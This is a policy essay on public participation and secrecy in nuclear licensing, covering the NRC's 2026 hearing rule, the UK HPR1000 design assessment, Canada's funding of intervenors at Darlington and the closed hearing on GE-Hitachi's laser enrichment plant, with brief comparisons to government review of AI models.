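A board can also refuse a licence temporarily. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the owner's quality controls. The board authorised the licence that October, after hearing more evidence about the owner's inspections of the work.

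Counting final rulings would understate opponents' influence, because it would leave out cases in which an applicant corrected its analysis or settled. It could also overstate their influence by including changes that the staff would have required anyway, as may have happened at Calvert Cliffs. Both effects are hard to measure, so a low success rate would not by itself show that contested hearings are useless.

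### The November 2026 rule

The NRC has tried to speed up contested hearings before. In 2004 it told boards to draw up a schedule for each case and report delays of 60 days or more, but declined to set general deadlines, according to a later NRC notice. It then adopted non-binding model milestones, which boards often missed. The model schedule allows about nine months for the evidentiary stage, from the event that triggers it to the board's decision, but the agency acknowledges that the average has been substantially longer.

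The new rule took effect on December 3, 2026, and applies to proceedings whose notices appear on or after that date. It sorts cases into three tracks, and each hearing notice must give a target date for completion. Gayed reports the following deadlines:

| | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | New reactors without an already approved design | Most licence renewals and amendments requested by the licensee | Certain small increases in a reactor's power |
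| Time to request a hearing | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Board's deadline for deciding admitted contentions | 135 days | 110 days | Not reported |
| Target completion after notice | 262 days | 217 days | 147–162 days |

The completion targets appear to cover only the time up to the board's decision. The Standard track allows 60 days for requests, 35 for the board to rule on them and 135 for its final decision, which leaves 32 days of the target for the parties to answer and reply. The Focused track leaves the same 32 days if the board rules on the requests within 30 days. The NRC expects most proceedings to take 11 to 13.5 months in total, and the extra time is probably for an appeal to the commissioners.

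The largest change is that the evidence stage must now begin immediately after the board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask the board to dismiss the contention or decide it without a hearing. Under the old approach, the hearing often did not begin until the staff had finished their technical review. The evidence stage should take about three and a half to four and a half months.

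The rule also ends the requirements that staff compile a hearing file and that boards hold oral hearings by default. Parties generally do not have to disclose internal text and voice messages, and they have 20 days to ask for Commission review, down from 25.

### Which proposals survived

The NRC had proposed a stricter version in March, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), and received 33 distinct comments. According to Gayed, the final rule dropped a plan to decide standing and the admissibility of contentions in separate rounds, and a requirement that petitioners present more of their case at the start. To compensate, the NRC added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines. It did not change the standing requirements or the tests for contentions.

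The proposal would also have required organisations and governments, but not individuals, to appear through lawyers. Gayed lists the right of non-lawyers to represent themselves as one of the NRC's retreats from the proposal, which suggests that it dropped the requirement. But individuals would have had that right under the proposal too, so it is unclear from his description whether a residents' group can still appear without a lawyer.

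It is also unclear whether the final rule abolishes discretionary intervention, as the NRC proposed. Neither the agency's announcement, as Newsroom America carried it, nor Gayed's account of the rule mentions discretionary intervention. Keeping the standing requirements unchanged would not preserve it, because it exists for people who fail to meet them. Boards rarely allowed it, so abolishing it would affect few cases. The lawyer requirement would matter more, because it would add a cost for every small organisation.

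### Speed and access

Supporters of the rule have a good argument about timing. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Executive Order 14300 calls for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months, compared with 25 months under the ADVANCE Act. A nine-month evidence stage that began only after the staff's review would take up half of those 18 months. When it proposed the rule, the NRC said its hearings had historically run well past the order's deadlines. Pillsbury, which represents applicants, welcomed the proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also supported faster hearings but asked the NRC to keep the public's chance to raise concerns.

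The NRC estimates that annual spending on contested cases by applicants, petitioners and the agency will fall by about 22%, from $59.9 million to $46.5 million. An applicant's work on each proceeding would fall from 3,925 hours to 3,025, but the evidence stage is supposed to be at least 50% shorter. If the work falls by less than a quarter while the time for much of it falls by half, each side will need more people working at once. A utility can hire another law firm for a few months, but a residents' group with one volunteer expert usually can't, and the NRC does not pay intervenors' costs as Canada's regulator sometimes does.

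Critics have a reasonable concern about access, even though the final rule did not make the admission tests stricter. Finding an expert who can identify a flaw in a long technical application is harder in 45 days than in 60. New York had about four months at Indian Point, and a similar renewal case would now normally get 45 days. Orrick broadly favoured the March proposal but warned that its shorter schedule and lawyer requirement could create practical difficulties for groups with fewer resources.

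Without strict tests, a board would spend months on sincere worries with no evidence behind them, and the applicant would have to pay to answer each one. But the tests also exclude people who have noticed a real problem and cannot afford an expert to document it. They can still speak at the new public meeting near the site, but nobody has to give them a written ruling.

The rule saves time mainly by holding the hearing alongside the staff's review and by cutting the period for writing contentions from 60 days to 45. The first change could save many months without the second. The shorter period saves only 15 days, and it makes participation harder when opponents most need time. The NRC could have kept 60 days for renewals, as it did for the most complex new reactors, and still achieved most of the time savings.

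When hearings are held early, opponents may have to present their evidence before they have seen the staff's conclusions. At Indian Point, New York revised its contention as the analysis changed. The March proposal would have set a date after which new or amended contentions faced a higher threshold, and Gayed does not list that provision among those the NRC dropped. If the NRC kept it, an opponent who found a flaw in a late staff report would have to meet the higher threshold to raise it. Boards can reduce this problem by postponing a hearing when the staff cannot yet take a position, but if they do this often, the rule will save less time than the NRC expects.

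## How the UK publishes a reactor design review without a hearing

Regulators in Great Britain can assess a reactor design before anyone chooses a site or applies for a licence. This review, called Generic Design Assessment (GDA), has no hearing, judges or opposing parties. The developer puts an edited version of its safety case online and answers public comments, and the regulators publish detailed reasons for their conclusions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses safety and security. The Environment Agency assesses radioactive waste, discharges and other environmental effects in England, and Natural Resources Wales takes part when a company may build the design in Wales.

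GDA is voluntary, and in that respect it resembles the US government's testing of AI models more than the NRC's licensing. A company can apply for a nuclear site licence without it, although the government expects reactor designers to take part. But under ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), a company that takes part must confirm before the assessment begins that it will be open and engage with the public. It must also agree to pay ONR's costs.

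### The steps and their results

The regulators created GDA in 2006 and later cut it from four steps to three. In Step 1, ONR and the developer agree on what the assessment will cover and identify where the developer's documents fall short of British expectations. In Step 2, ONR looks for fundamental flaws that could rule the design out. In Step 3, its inspectors examine the detailed evidence by reading a sample of the documents. ONR expects the steps to take about 12, 12 and 24 months.

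If ONR is satisfied at the end of Step 3, it issues a design acceptance confirmation. The Environment Agency's equivalent is a statement of design acceptability. If significant but fixable problems remain, ONR can issue an interim confirmation. It can also refuse confirmation. A developer can stop after Step 2, but it then receives only a "GDA statement" giving ONR's view of whether the design could be acceptable.

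None of these documents is legally binding. Whoever builds the plant still needs a site licence, ONR's permission to start safety-related construction, environmental permits and planning permission. But a confirmation lasts ten years, and ONR does not reassess what it has accepted unless the design changes or new information casts doubt on it. So in practice, GDA settles many safety questions before the site-specific stage, when local residents are more likely to pay attention.

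| Step | What the developer publishes | What the regulators publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | A website about the design | A notice that the assessment has begun; later, a report with the agreed scope, the timetable and any open questions |
| 2. Fundamental assessment | Safety, security and environmental submissions, with redactions; answers to comments | Shortfalls that need new work, with the developer's plans to fix them; a report and a statement of remaining gaps |
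| 3. Detailed assessment | Updated submissions; answers to more comments | Further shortfalls and plans; assessment reports, the decision and a list of matters for the future operator |

ONR grades the problems it finds. During the assessment, it sends the developer a regulatory query when it needs more information, a regulatory observation when fixing a possible shortfall will take new work, and a regulatory issue when the shortfall could prevent approval. It publishes the observations and issues. At the end, it may raise "GDA issues", which are significant problems that the developer must resolve before ONR will give full approval, and "assessment findings", which it is willing to leave to the plant's future operator, often because the answer depends on the site or on equipment not yet chosen.

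### The assessment of the UK HPR1000

The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese pressurised water reactor that China General Nuclear Power Corporation and the French utility EDF proposed to build at Bradwell in Essex. Its assessment followed the older four-step process, beginning in January 2017 and ending in February 2022, when both regulators approved the design. The figures below come from ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), the document list in ONR's *UK HPR1000 reports* and the Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 design* (2022).

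| | ONR | Environment Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at the final step | A summary and 22 topic reports | A decision document and 8 topic reports |
| GDA issues left open | None | None; it had listed 6 potential issues a year earlier |
| Assessment findings for the future operator | 243 | 45 |

ONR had also published 20 reports after Step 2 and a summary after Step 3, which makes 44 in all. More than 40 of its inspectors worked on the final step. Over the five years, ONR sent the developer 1,681 queries and 56 observations, and the developer made 95 changes to the Chinese reference design. Improvements during the assessment included replacing fibrous insulation with metal insulation and making the ventilation systems more varied.

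Most of the 288 findings are requests for evidence that will exist only once an operator has a site and a detailed design, so the total is not a count of known safety faults. Anyone following a later project can use the findings as a public list of what the regulators still expect to see.

The published reasons are also specific enough for an outsider to dispute without seeing any confidential document. British law requires a developer to reduce risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR disclosed that the estimated risk from the UK HPR1000 was slightly above its objective on one numerical target, though well below the upper level. It accepted the result because it was content that the developer had reduced the overall risk as far as reasonably practicable.

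### What stayed out of public view

Before publishing its documents, the developer redacted passages as commercially sensitive, export-controlled or "sensitive nuclear information", a category defined in anti-terrorism legislation. None of these grounds protects internal deliberation, which the US government has cited as a reason to withhold its AI review framework. ONR publishes its assessment reports even though it calls them internal documents.

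Developers have an interest in redacting too much. In its guidance, ONR tells them to give a reason for each protective marking and to avoid overprotecting information. Even when material is marked, UK freedom-of-information law requires the regulators to consider whether releasing it would be in the public interest.

ONR can explain much of a security assessment publicly while withholding the sensitive details. Its 57-page *Step 4 Assessment of Security for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) describes how the developer analysed theft, sabotage and cyberattack, concludes that the developer's security case is adequate and lists five findings. The report omits the details of the security "outcomes" and "postures" that a future site should achieve, and states at that point that they are sensitive nuclear information.

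Readers still have to trust the conclusion. Lowry (2017) criticises the secrecy over an earlier design, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, and quotes ONR's statement that the company had produced a well-defined list of areas needing protection. Nobody can check that statement without seeing the list.

Redacted text was only part of what the public could not see. The developer sent ONR more than 3,400 documents in the final step alone, but UK HPR1000's web page *Step 4* lists only nine, including the main safety, security and environmental reports. The 1,681 queries are not among the material that ONR says it publishes, so most of the detailed exchange between inspectors and developer stayed private. ONR may also conceal who did the work. It redacted the author's name from its *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024), whereas the NRC's staff witnesses answered questions in public at the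 Vogtle hearing.

### What public comments changed

Anyone can comment on a design through the developer's website or by post, and the developer replies rather than the regulators. Under ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023), the developer should normally reply within 30 days and send the regulators a copy. If it thinks a comment is outside its responsibilities, the regulators decide whether it has to respond. The process is not meant to encourage "a continuing debate", so anyone unconvinced by the reply has to submit a new comment. The regulators use comments and replies to inform their work "where relevant", but they do not have to rule on each point.

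The UK HPR1000 drew 73 comments in nearly four years, 16 of them out of scope. *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, from the company behind the Bradwell B project, describes this as similar to the response to earlier designs. The Environment Agency also ran a 12-week consultation with nine public events, which produced another 16 responses relevant to ONR's work.

Many people wanted to discuss matters that GDA does not cover. According to UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes*, these included national nuclear policy and the plans for Bradwell itself.

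There is little sign that the comments affected the design. ONR reported that its assessment had covered every technical matter within scope that the comments raised, but it did not identify any comment that revealed something its inspectors had missed. The only change it credited to outsiders was a new section in its own report explaining how it had considered the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles. Campaign groups had asked for this explanation in meetings separate from the comments process.

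*Evaluation of consultation on GDA of Hitachi GE's UK ABWR*, an official review of the previous assessment, similarly found that public engagement had been valuable mainly for showing openness and building trust. It found that engagement had done less to inform the assessments, because of the nature of the comments and the technical content. The inspectors may already have found the important problems, or commenters may have lacked the expertise or supporting documents to find others. The available evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

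### Designs under assessment in late 2026

The Rolls-Royce SMR, a small British reactor, has been in Step 3 since the summer of 2024. It is the first design to go through the revised process, according to World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment*, which gave August 2026 as the completion date. ONR's date is December 2026, and neither regulator appeared to have announced a decision by the start of that month. In March the government granted the design "regulatory justification", a separate decision on whether a nuclear technology's benefits outweigh its harms.

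Two other small reactors have completed Step 2. GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 did so in December 2025 (Dalton, 2025, *BWRX-300 Small Modular Reactor Passes Step 2 Of UK’s Generic Design Assessment*). The other is Holtec's SMR-300, which the regulators concluded could "potentially" be built and run safely (World Nuclear News, *Holtec SMR design clears key UK regulatory stage*). The word "potentially" matters because ONR does not examine the detailed evidence until Step 3.

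Two more designs are at an earlier stage. TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor entered the process in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). In September the government directed the regulators to start assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

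### Published reasons without cross-examination

GDA's main strength is that the public gets detailed reasons even if nobody objects. An unopposed US application has been handled in much the same way since the NRC dropped its sufficiency review. But ONR also reports at the end of each step, so outsiders can see its concerns while the developer can still change the design cheaply.

The main weakness is that outsiders cannot question the inspectors or the developer's experts under oath, or obtain a ruling on a specific objection. In a GDA, New York could have submitted its objection to the Indian Point cleanup figures as a comment and received the developer's reply. If the regulators had accepted that reply, New York could not have appealed through the comments process. A developer that disagrees with ONR, however, can complain to the chief nuclear inspector and then ask for a formal review.

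GDA also makes disagreement among the regulators harder to see. ONR appointed a senior sponsor for safety topics that spanned several disciplines, to help resolve differences of professional opinion and reach a single position. It also commissioned an internal review, which confirmed that the team had followed its procedures. Neither the sponsor nor the review replaces a published dissent like Jaczko's at Vogtle.

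A right to cross-examine would probably not have helped most people who commented on the UK HPR1000. They would have needed lawyers and experts to use it, as New York did, and the rules of the British comments process do not provide funding for experts.

More of the discussion between companies and regulators may move outside GDA. In September 2025, ONR (2025) responded to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which was reviewing nuclear regulation for the government, and welcomed further use of regulatory "sandboxes". In a sandbox, companies and regulators try out ideas without a formal permission process, which could reveal problems earlier. But GDA's publication rules apply only to the assessment, so the regulators would have to decide separately what to disclose about advice they gave in a sandbox.

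A government testing AI models could borrow much of this without holding a hearing. It could make publication a condition of voluntary testing, as GDA does, and mark each omission with the reason for it. Public comment would be harder to copy. A GDA takes about four years, and the developer has 30 days to answer a single comment. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's entire period of early access to a model is also 30 days. Officials could publish their reasons when the model came out, but they would have little time to collect comments and consider the developer's answers before then.

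## How Canada pays outsiders to take part in nuclear hearings

Canada still decides major reactor licences at full public hearings, and it pays some of the critics who take part. At the regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), staff review an application and recommend a decision, and a separate tribunal, called the Commission, makes the decision. Outsiders can take part without getting a contention admitted, which a US contested hearing would require, but the Commission does not have to rule on each of their objections separately.

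### The hearing on the Darlington reactor

In April 2025 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission allowed Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which the province of Ontario owns, to build a BWRX-300 beside its existing Darlington nuclear station. The same small reactor design completed Step 2 of the British assessment later that year. The Commission's *Record of Decision* (2025) describes how the hearing worked.

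OPG applied in October 2022. In June 2024, the Commission announced a hearing in two parts and invited written submissions by November 4. On October 2, OPG and the CNSC staff presented their cases online. The commissioners questioned them and later sent more questions in writing. The second part took five days in January 2025, in a convention centre in Ajax, Ontario, with a live webcast. Outsiders raised objections, and the commissioners put many of these to OPG, the reactor's designer and the staff. In all, 85 intervenors made written or oral submissions.

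The law required the commissioners to be satisfied that OPG was qualified to build the reactor and would adequately protect health, safety, the environment and national security and uphold Canada's international obligations. They also had to decide whether the government had met its constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples whose rights the project might affect. Their record of decision runs to more than 100 pages. On each topic, it sets out OPG's evidence, the staff's view, which intervenors objected, the replies they received and the Commission's conclusion. Footnotes cite transcript pages, so readers can check most of the exchanges.

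### How the funding works

The CNSC created its Participant Funding Program in 2011. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program Guide*, an award goes through five steps:

1. The CNSC announces how much money it is offering for a particular hearing.
2. Individuals, Indigenous groups and non-profit organisations apply. They must show a direct local interest, relevant Indigenous or community knowledge, rights that the project may affect, or useful new information.
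3. A review committee from outside the CNSC recommends awards, and CNSC management makes the final decision.
4. The recipient signs an agreement to do specific work, such as reviewing the application and submitting comments to the Commission.
5. After doing the work, the recipient reports its costs, and the CNSC reimburses them up to the limit of the award. Recipients who cannot start without money may ask for up to half in advance.

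The programme covers experts' fees, travel, administrative costs and payments to Indigenous elders. It also covers legal advice, but not salaries or legal representation. Recipients pay any costs the award doesn't cover. The CNSC recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, so the nuclear industry indirectly pays for much of the programme.

Darlington had an earlier hearing, in January 2024, on whether an old environmental assessment could cover the new design. The table gives the awards for both hearings in Canadian dollars. The figures come from the record of decision and two Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission notices, both titled *Participant Funding Program decision* (2023 and 2024).

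| Purpose | Offered | Requested | Approved | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental hearing | $100,000 | $342,825 | $113,221 | 9 of 11 applicants |
| Construction licence hearing | $150,000 | $299,017 | $191,864 | All 11 applicants |
| Extra meetings between First Nations and CNSC staff | Not stated | Not stated | $106,490 | 3 |

About $118,000 of the $191,864 awarded for the construction licence went to six Indigenous groups. Four non-profit organisations and one individual shared the other $74,000. Most of the 85 intervenors received no award.

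The CNSC, as regulator, decides which of its critics to pay, which is an obvious weakness. The review committee is a limited safeguard. The guide calls for at least three members, but the notice for the environmental hearing names only two, both retired from the federal government. However, the CNSC publishes every award, which would make favouritism easier to spot, and at Darlington it funded groups that flatly opposed the licence.

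### What the funded experts contributed

The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, one of those groups, was awarded up to $17,020. *Intervenor Submission* (Edwards and Nijhawan, 2024), written by the coalition's co-founder and a nuclear safety engineer, contained the most detailed technical criticism. It focused on the valves that seal the BWRX-300's reactor vessel if a pipe breaks. The valves keep the cooling water in the vessel while a separate condenser removes the heat, so the designers left out the emergency cooling system that most power reactors have. Edwards and Nijhawan argued that if a valve stuck open after a large break, the water would drain away and the fuel could be badly damaged. They noted that a relief valve had stuck open in the Three Mile Island accident.

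The Commission's decision dealt with their main objections as follows:

| Objection | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A valve could fail to close | Each pipe has two valves in a row, and either can seal it | OPG must update its reliability analysis when the design is final |
| The two shutdown systems are not independent | OPG said they were functionally independent; staff said they were not fully independent, because both insert the same control rods | OPG must supply more information before laying the foundation |
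| OPG wrongly assumes that some pipes will not break suddenly | Staff said OPG had not yet shown that its approach was as safe as the usual analysis | OPG must supply more information at set stages of construction |
| There is no emergency diesel power | The design has two standby diesel generators and batteries that last 72 hours | Staff found this sufficient for now |
| The design is too incomplete to license | The law does not require a complete design, and OPG said the standard plant design was 95% complete | The Commission rejected the objection |

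The reply about the valves was a direct answer, because it explained why one stuck valve would not be enough to drain the vessel. The experts did best on the shutdown systems, where CNSC staff publicly contradicted OPG. But the CNSC had already questioned the systems' independence in an earlier review of the design, according to World Nuclear News' *BWRX-300 completes Phases 1 & 2 of Canadian pre-licensing review* (2023), so the experts made a known problem more visible. They also made the weak argument that the NRC's staff shared their view that a construction licence was premature. CNSC staff replied that the NRC had not yet received an application to build a BWRX-300.

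Smaller awards paid for narrower work. Paul Sedran, who was awarded up to $3,000, analysed vibration in the tubes of the plant's main condenser. OPG gave him technical information but said it had already considered vibration and would do a detailed calculation later. Northwatch, a non-profit awarded up to $23,033, asked why the accident analysis differed from the one for an earlier reactor by the same designer. Staff answered that the two designs differed and that some of the same accidents had different names.

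The funded First Nations had a clearer effect on the licence. The four Michi Saagiig Nations, whose traditional territory includes the site, wanted the regulator to be able to hold OPG to its promises to work with them. The staff proposed a licence condition requiring OPG to work with the Nations throughout construction, and the Commission adopted it, saying it was responding to their request.

None of the technical objections stopped the Commission from granting the licence, and it left several of them for its staff to settle. It set three "hold points", stages at which OPG must stop until the CNSC consents to further work, and let a senior official, Ramzi Jammal, give that consent. The first came before OPG could install the reactor building's foundation. OPG asked for consent on March 25, 2026, the staff dated their assessment March 27, and Jammal consented on March 30. Jammal (2026),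 in *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*, wrote that OPG had met all the conditions and cited the staff's assessment, but did not give its reasoning. The letter doesn't explain how OPG satisfied the staff about the shutdown systems, even though the disagreement had been public.

OPG applied for an operating licence in the same month, and the Commission will hold a public hearing on the application, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Darlington New Nuclear Project*. Intervenors can ask again then, but OPG may already have built much of the plant, which would make design changes more expensive.

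### The US ban and the arguments over funding

The NRC could not copy the Canadian programme without a change in the law. In 1992 Congress permanently barred the agency from using its appropriations to pay intervenors' expenses, and earlier annual spending laws contained similar bans. States and private donors can still pay for a case, as New York did at Indian Point.

Supporters of funding argue that it gives the decision-maker better evidence and makes the contest less unequal. The Darlington case partly supports the first argument. The funded experts raised specific, checkable objections, and the commissioners used them to question OPG and the staff. No one can know how many of these questions the commissioners would have asked anyway. One commissioner had already doubted, at the October session, whether the design was complete enough to justify a licence.

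The second argument is weaker because the awards are small. At $200 an hour, for example, the coalition's award would buy about 85 hours of an expert's time, while the NRC expects an applicant to spend 3,025 hours on a contested case under its new rule. Funding on the Canadian scale can pay someone to read the main documents and write a critique, but not to redo the applicant's analysis.

There is little sign that the funding caused delay at Darlington, though opponents object that a company should not have to pay for its own delay. The CNSC offered the money a year before the hearing began, so recipients could study the application while the staff were still reviewing it, and the Commission decided less than three months after the hearing ended. The risk of delay would be greater in the United States, where an intervenor could use the money to litigate a contention through a hearing and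 an appeal. A US programme could reduce that risk by copying Canada's rule against paying for legal representation and by capping each award.

The other common objection is that funding supports the same professional critics every time. Many recipients do come back. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2024) funded eight recipients for a hearing on the existing Darlington station, and seven of them also had funding for the new reactor. Four of the seven were First Nations with rights in the area, who would naturally take part in both. Experienced groups may also need less time to find the important parts of a long application. Repeat funding would be more worrying if newcomers got nothing, but every applicant for the construction hearing received an award.

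The programme was still running in November 2026, when it was offering up to $300,000 to help people take part in the licence renewal of Chalk River Laboratories, a nuclear research site in Ontario, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program*.

A government could pay outside experts to examine an AI approval in the same way, but they would need material like the staff report, hearing transcript and company documents that Edwards and Nijhawan used.

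### Chalk River and the limits of a hearing

A dispute over nuclear waste at Chalk River tested whether a long public hearing amounts to adequate consultation. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, which runs the site, wanted to build a disposal facility for low-level radioactive waste about a kilometre from the Ottawa River. The Commission held hearings in 2022, then kept the record open into 2023 so that two Algonquin First Nations, including Kebaowek, could submit more evidence. It heard final arguments in August 2023 and approved the facility in January 2024.

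Kebaowek asked the Federal Court to quash the decision. It argued that the Commission had wrongly declined to apply the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples when deciding whether the government had met its duty to consult. Canada passed a law in 2021 to implement the Declaration, which calls for "free, prior and informed consent" before anyone stores hazardous material on Indigenous land.

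In February 2025 the court ruled largely in Kebaowek's favour (*Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*). It held that the consultation was inadequate and that the Declaration should have guided it. The consent standard required a serious effort to reach agreement, through a process that took account of the community's laws and practices, but it did not give Kebaowek a veto. The court ordered the CNSC and the company to resume consultation.

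More hearing days or larger awards would probably not have fixed this problem. At a public hearing, everyone addresses the tribunal under its rules and timetable. The government owes the duty to consult to a particular people, and has to discuss the project with them while it is still willing to change its plans. The ruling rests on Indigenous rights, so it does not entitle other members of the public to more than a hearing.

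The Commission cited the ruling about six weeks later in its Darlington decision and accepted that the Declaration informs the duty to consult. It found that the government had met that duty at Darlington, and it ordered its staff and OPG to carry out a long list of commitments, including support for a study of the nuclear industry's cumulative effects on the Michi Saagiig Nations. The extra $106,490 for First Nations at Darlington also paid for meetings with staff outside the hearing. Such meetings are closer to what the court required at Chalk River than speaking at a hearing is.

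Canadian Nuclear Laboratories appealed, and the Federal Court of Appeal heard the case on October 8, 2025, according to the Algonquins of Pikwakanagan First Nation's *Near Surface Disposal Facility (NSDF) Judicial Review Appeal & Intervenor Hearings*. In May 2026, the company lost a separate appeal over a permit to build in the habitat of protected species, according to its *Update on CNL appeal concerning SARA Permit for NSDF* (2026). That appeal did not concern the consultation with Kebaowek.

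The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) began planning the new consultation before the appeal hearing. Its *Consultation with Kebaowek First Nation on the near surface disposal facility* schedules a new Commission decision on the duty to consult for the fall of 2026, more than two and a half years after the original approval.

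## How nuclear hearings handle security and commercial secrets

The experts who criticised the Darlington reactor could read the documents they needed. Some nuclear applications contain material that would help a saboteur, a competitor or a foreign weapons programme. The NRC usually withholds that material, publishes the rest of the record and lets outsiders apply to read what it withheld.

### The NRC's categories of protected information

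Final NRC records are generally public. Under section 2.390 of its regulations (eCFR, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*), the NRC weighs the case for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. Protected material falls into four main categories, and access rules get stricter as the likely harm from disclosure increases.

| Category | What it covers | Which outsiders may see it |
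|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information | Trade secrets and confidential business information | People who show a need for it and accept a non-disclosure agreement or protective order |
| Sensitive unclassified information | Proprietary information, plus security-related details that are neither classified nor Safeguards Information | The same people |
| Safeguards Information | Unclassified details of how a site protects itself and its nuclear material from theft and sabotage | People with a "need to know" who also pass a background check |
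| Classified information | National-security secrets and Restricted Data, which includes weapons design and methods of producing nuclear material | People with a need for it and the right security clearance |

Under the NRC's *Availability of Official Records* (2003), a company that wants to keep information in an application confidential must mark the specific passages, not the whole application, and give detailed reasons. If it withholds part of an environmental document, it must provide a public summary of the missing content, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information*.

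A company cannot choose whether to keep Restricted Data secret. Anyone in the United States who invents something useful for producing nuclear material must report it to the Department of Energy or apply for a patent, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). The department can then order the inventor to protect the work as classified, so a private company can own a technology that it is not allowed to describe in public.

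### How an opponent gets access

The NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2010), which opened the case of a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina, set out the procedure for unclassified secrets:

1. Within 10 days of the hearing notice, the opponent writes to the NRC. The letter must describe the interest that the licence could harm and explain why the public version of a document is not enough to write a contention.
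2. Anyone who wants Safeguards Information must also name each person who would read it, link it to a specific contention and show that someone on the team has the expertise to use it. Each reader submits fingerprints, a background questionnaire and $200.
3. Within another 10 days, NRC staff decide whether the opponent is likely to have standing and really needs the information. For Safeguards Information, a separate office then checks whether each reader is trustworthy.
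4. Successful applicants may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept a protective order. They can read Safeguards Information at an approved site or, after an inspection, store it themselves.
5. The opponent has at least 25 days after getting access to file contentions based on the material.

If the staff refuse access to sensitive unclassified information, the opponent has five days to challenge the refusal before a judge. A company also has five days to object if the staff grant access and disclosure would harm its interests outside the case.

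This procedure lets opponents see secret evidence before a board has admitted any of their contentions. They need this early access because a contention must identify the disputed parts of the application. But someone who wants Safeguards Information has to explain, before reading it, which contention it would support, and according to the notice, broad requests would probably fail. Ten days is also very little time to read the public version, find the gaps and recruit a qualified expert. The NRC's staff, who often side with the applicant, make the first decision on access.

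Anyone given access to classified information needs a full security clearance and an approved place to keep it. The same access rules apply to the opponent's lawyers, the company's employees and the NRC's own staff. The judges cannot review officials' decisions to classify information. The NRC clears the opponent's own lawyers and experts, whereas some courts outside nuclear law appoint cleared advocates to act for a party who may not see the evidence.

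The NRC still uses access orders of this kind. Its *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) includes one for a second laser enrichment plant, in Kentucky.

### The closed hearing on laser enrichment

GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment applied in June 2009 to build the North Carolina plant, about six miles north of Wilmington. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Existing plants mostly used centrifuges, but the company wanted to use a laser process called SILEX. The process and parts of the application were classified.

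The NRC held four sets of public meetings in Wilmington between 2008 and 2012 but received no requests for a contested hearing (NRC, 2012). The law still required a hearing, so three judges from a licensing board reviewed the staff's work. No opponent took part as a party, so nobody outside the company and the government questioned the witnesses on the secret evidence.

The judges took evidence in Rockville, Maryland, on July 11 and 12, 2012, and excluded the public on both days. WHQR's *GE-Hitachi uranium enrichment final license review to be private meeting* (2012) reported that one judge called this the only "practical" arrangement and that a nuclear watchdog group had asked the board not to close the entire proceeding.

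A week later, the board published the NRC's *Order (Concerning Evidence Admitted During the Proceeding)* (2012), which listed the exhibits and marked the public ones. Eighteen of the company's 23 admitted exhibits were public.

| Subject | What the public could read | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Accident hazards | An edited safety evaluation by NRC staff; their public answers to the judges' questions | The full safety evaluation; the company's testimony; part of its safety analysis |
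| Licensing a design that was still changing | The company's testimony and slides | The hearing discussion |
| Need for the plant, costs and alternatives | Testimony from both sides; a market study | An appendix to the environmental statement; the hearing discussion |
| Environmental monitoring | The company's testimony and slides | The hearing discussion |

The list makes the decision to close both days look too broad. The company's testimony on accident hazards was marked "Secret, Restricted Data", and a follow-up question about the lasers could easily have drawn out something classified. But the company had already filed public testimony on the uranium market and environmental monitoring, and the board could probably have discussed those subjects in open session before clearing the room. The judge was partly right about practicality, since a witness can stray into classified matters on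 any topic, but that risk seems small for most of the economic evidence.

The public documents could still explain much about safety. The NRC (2012) published the judges' questions to the staff along with the answers. In one question, the judges observed that much of the plant resembled enrichment plants the agency had licensed before, and suggested that most of the safety risk might come from operations outside the area that housed the laser process. Such risks can be discussed without explaining how the lasers work. The staff also published their conclusion that the plant would not pose an undue risk to workers or the public.

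Outsiders could not check the accident analysis for the laser process itself or some evidence that was only commercially sensitive. For example, the staff's exhibits included a public guide to validating the computer codes that predict accidental chain reactions. The company's report on validating its own code was proprietary, so readers could not tell whether it had done the kind of validation the guide described.

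The exhibits also included a formal disagreement among NRC employees over how to license new fuel plants, along with the managers' replies. An agency could have tried to withhold such papers as internal deliberation, but these were public and helped show why the staff considered the company's design detailed enough to license.

Secrecy delayed the decision only slightly. The judges had hoped to issue it in August, but they needed until September to safeguard the nonpublic material, according to the NRC's *Notice of Expected Date of Initial Decision* (2012). They authorised the licence on September 19, and the staff issued it six days later. The decision had classified and unclassified parts, and the judges asked the parties to propose redactions even to the unclassified part, according to *US nuclear commission authorizes laser enrichment* (2012).

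### The objection about nuclear weapons

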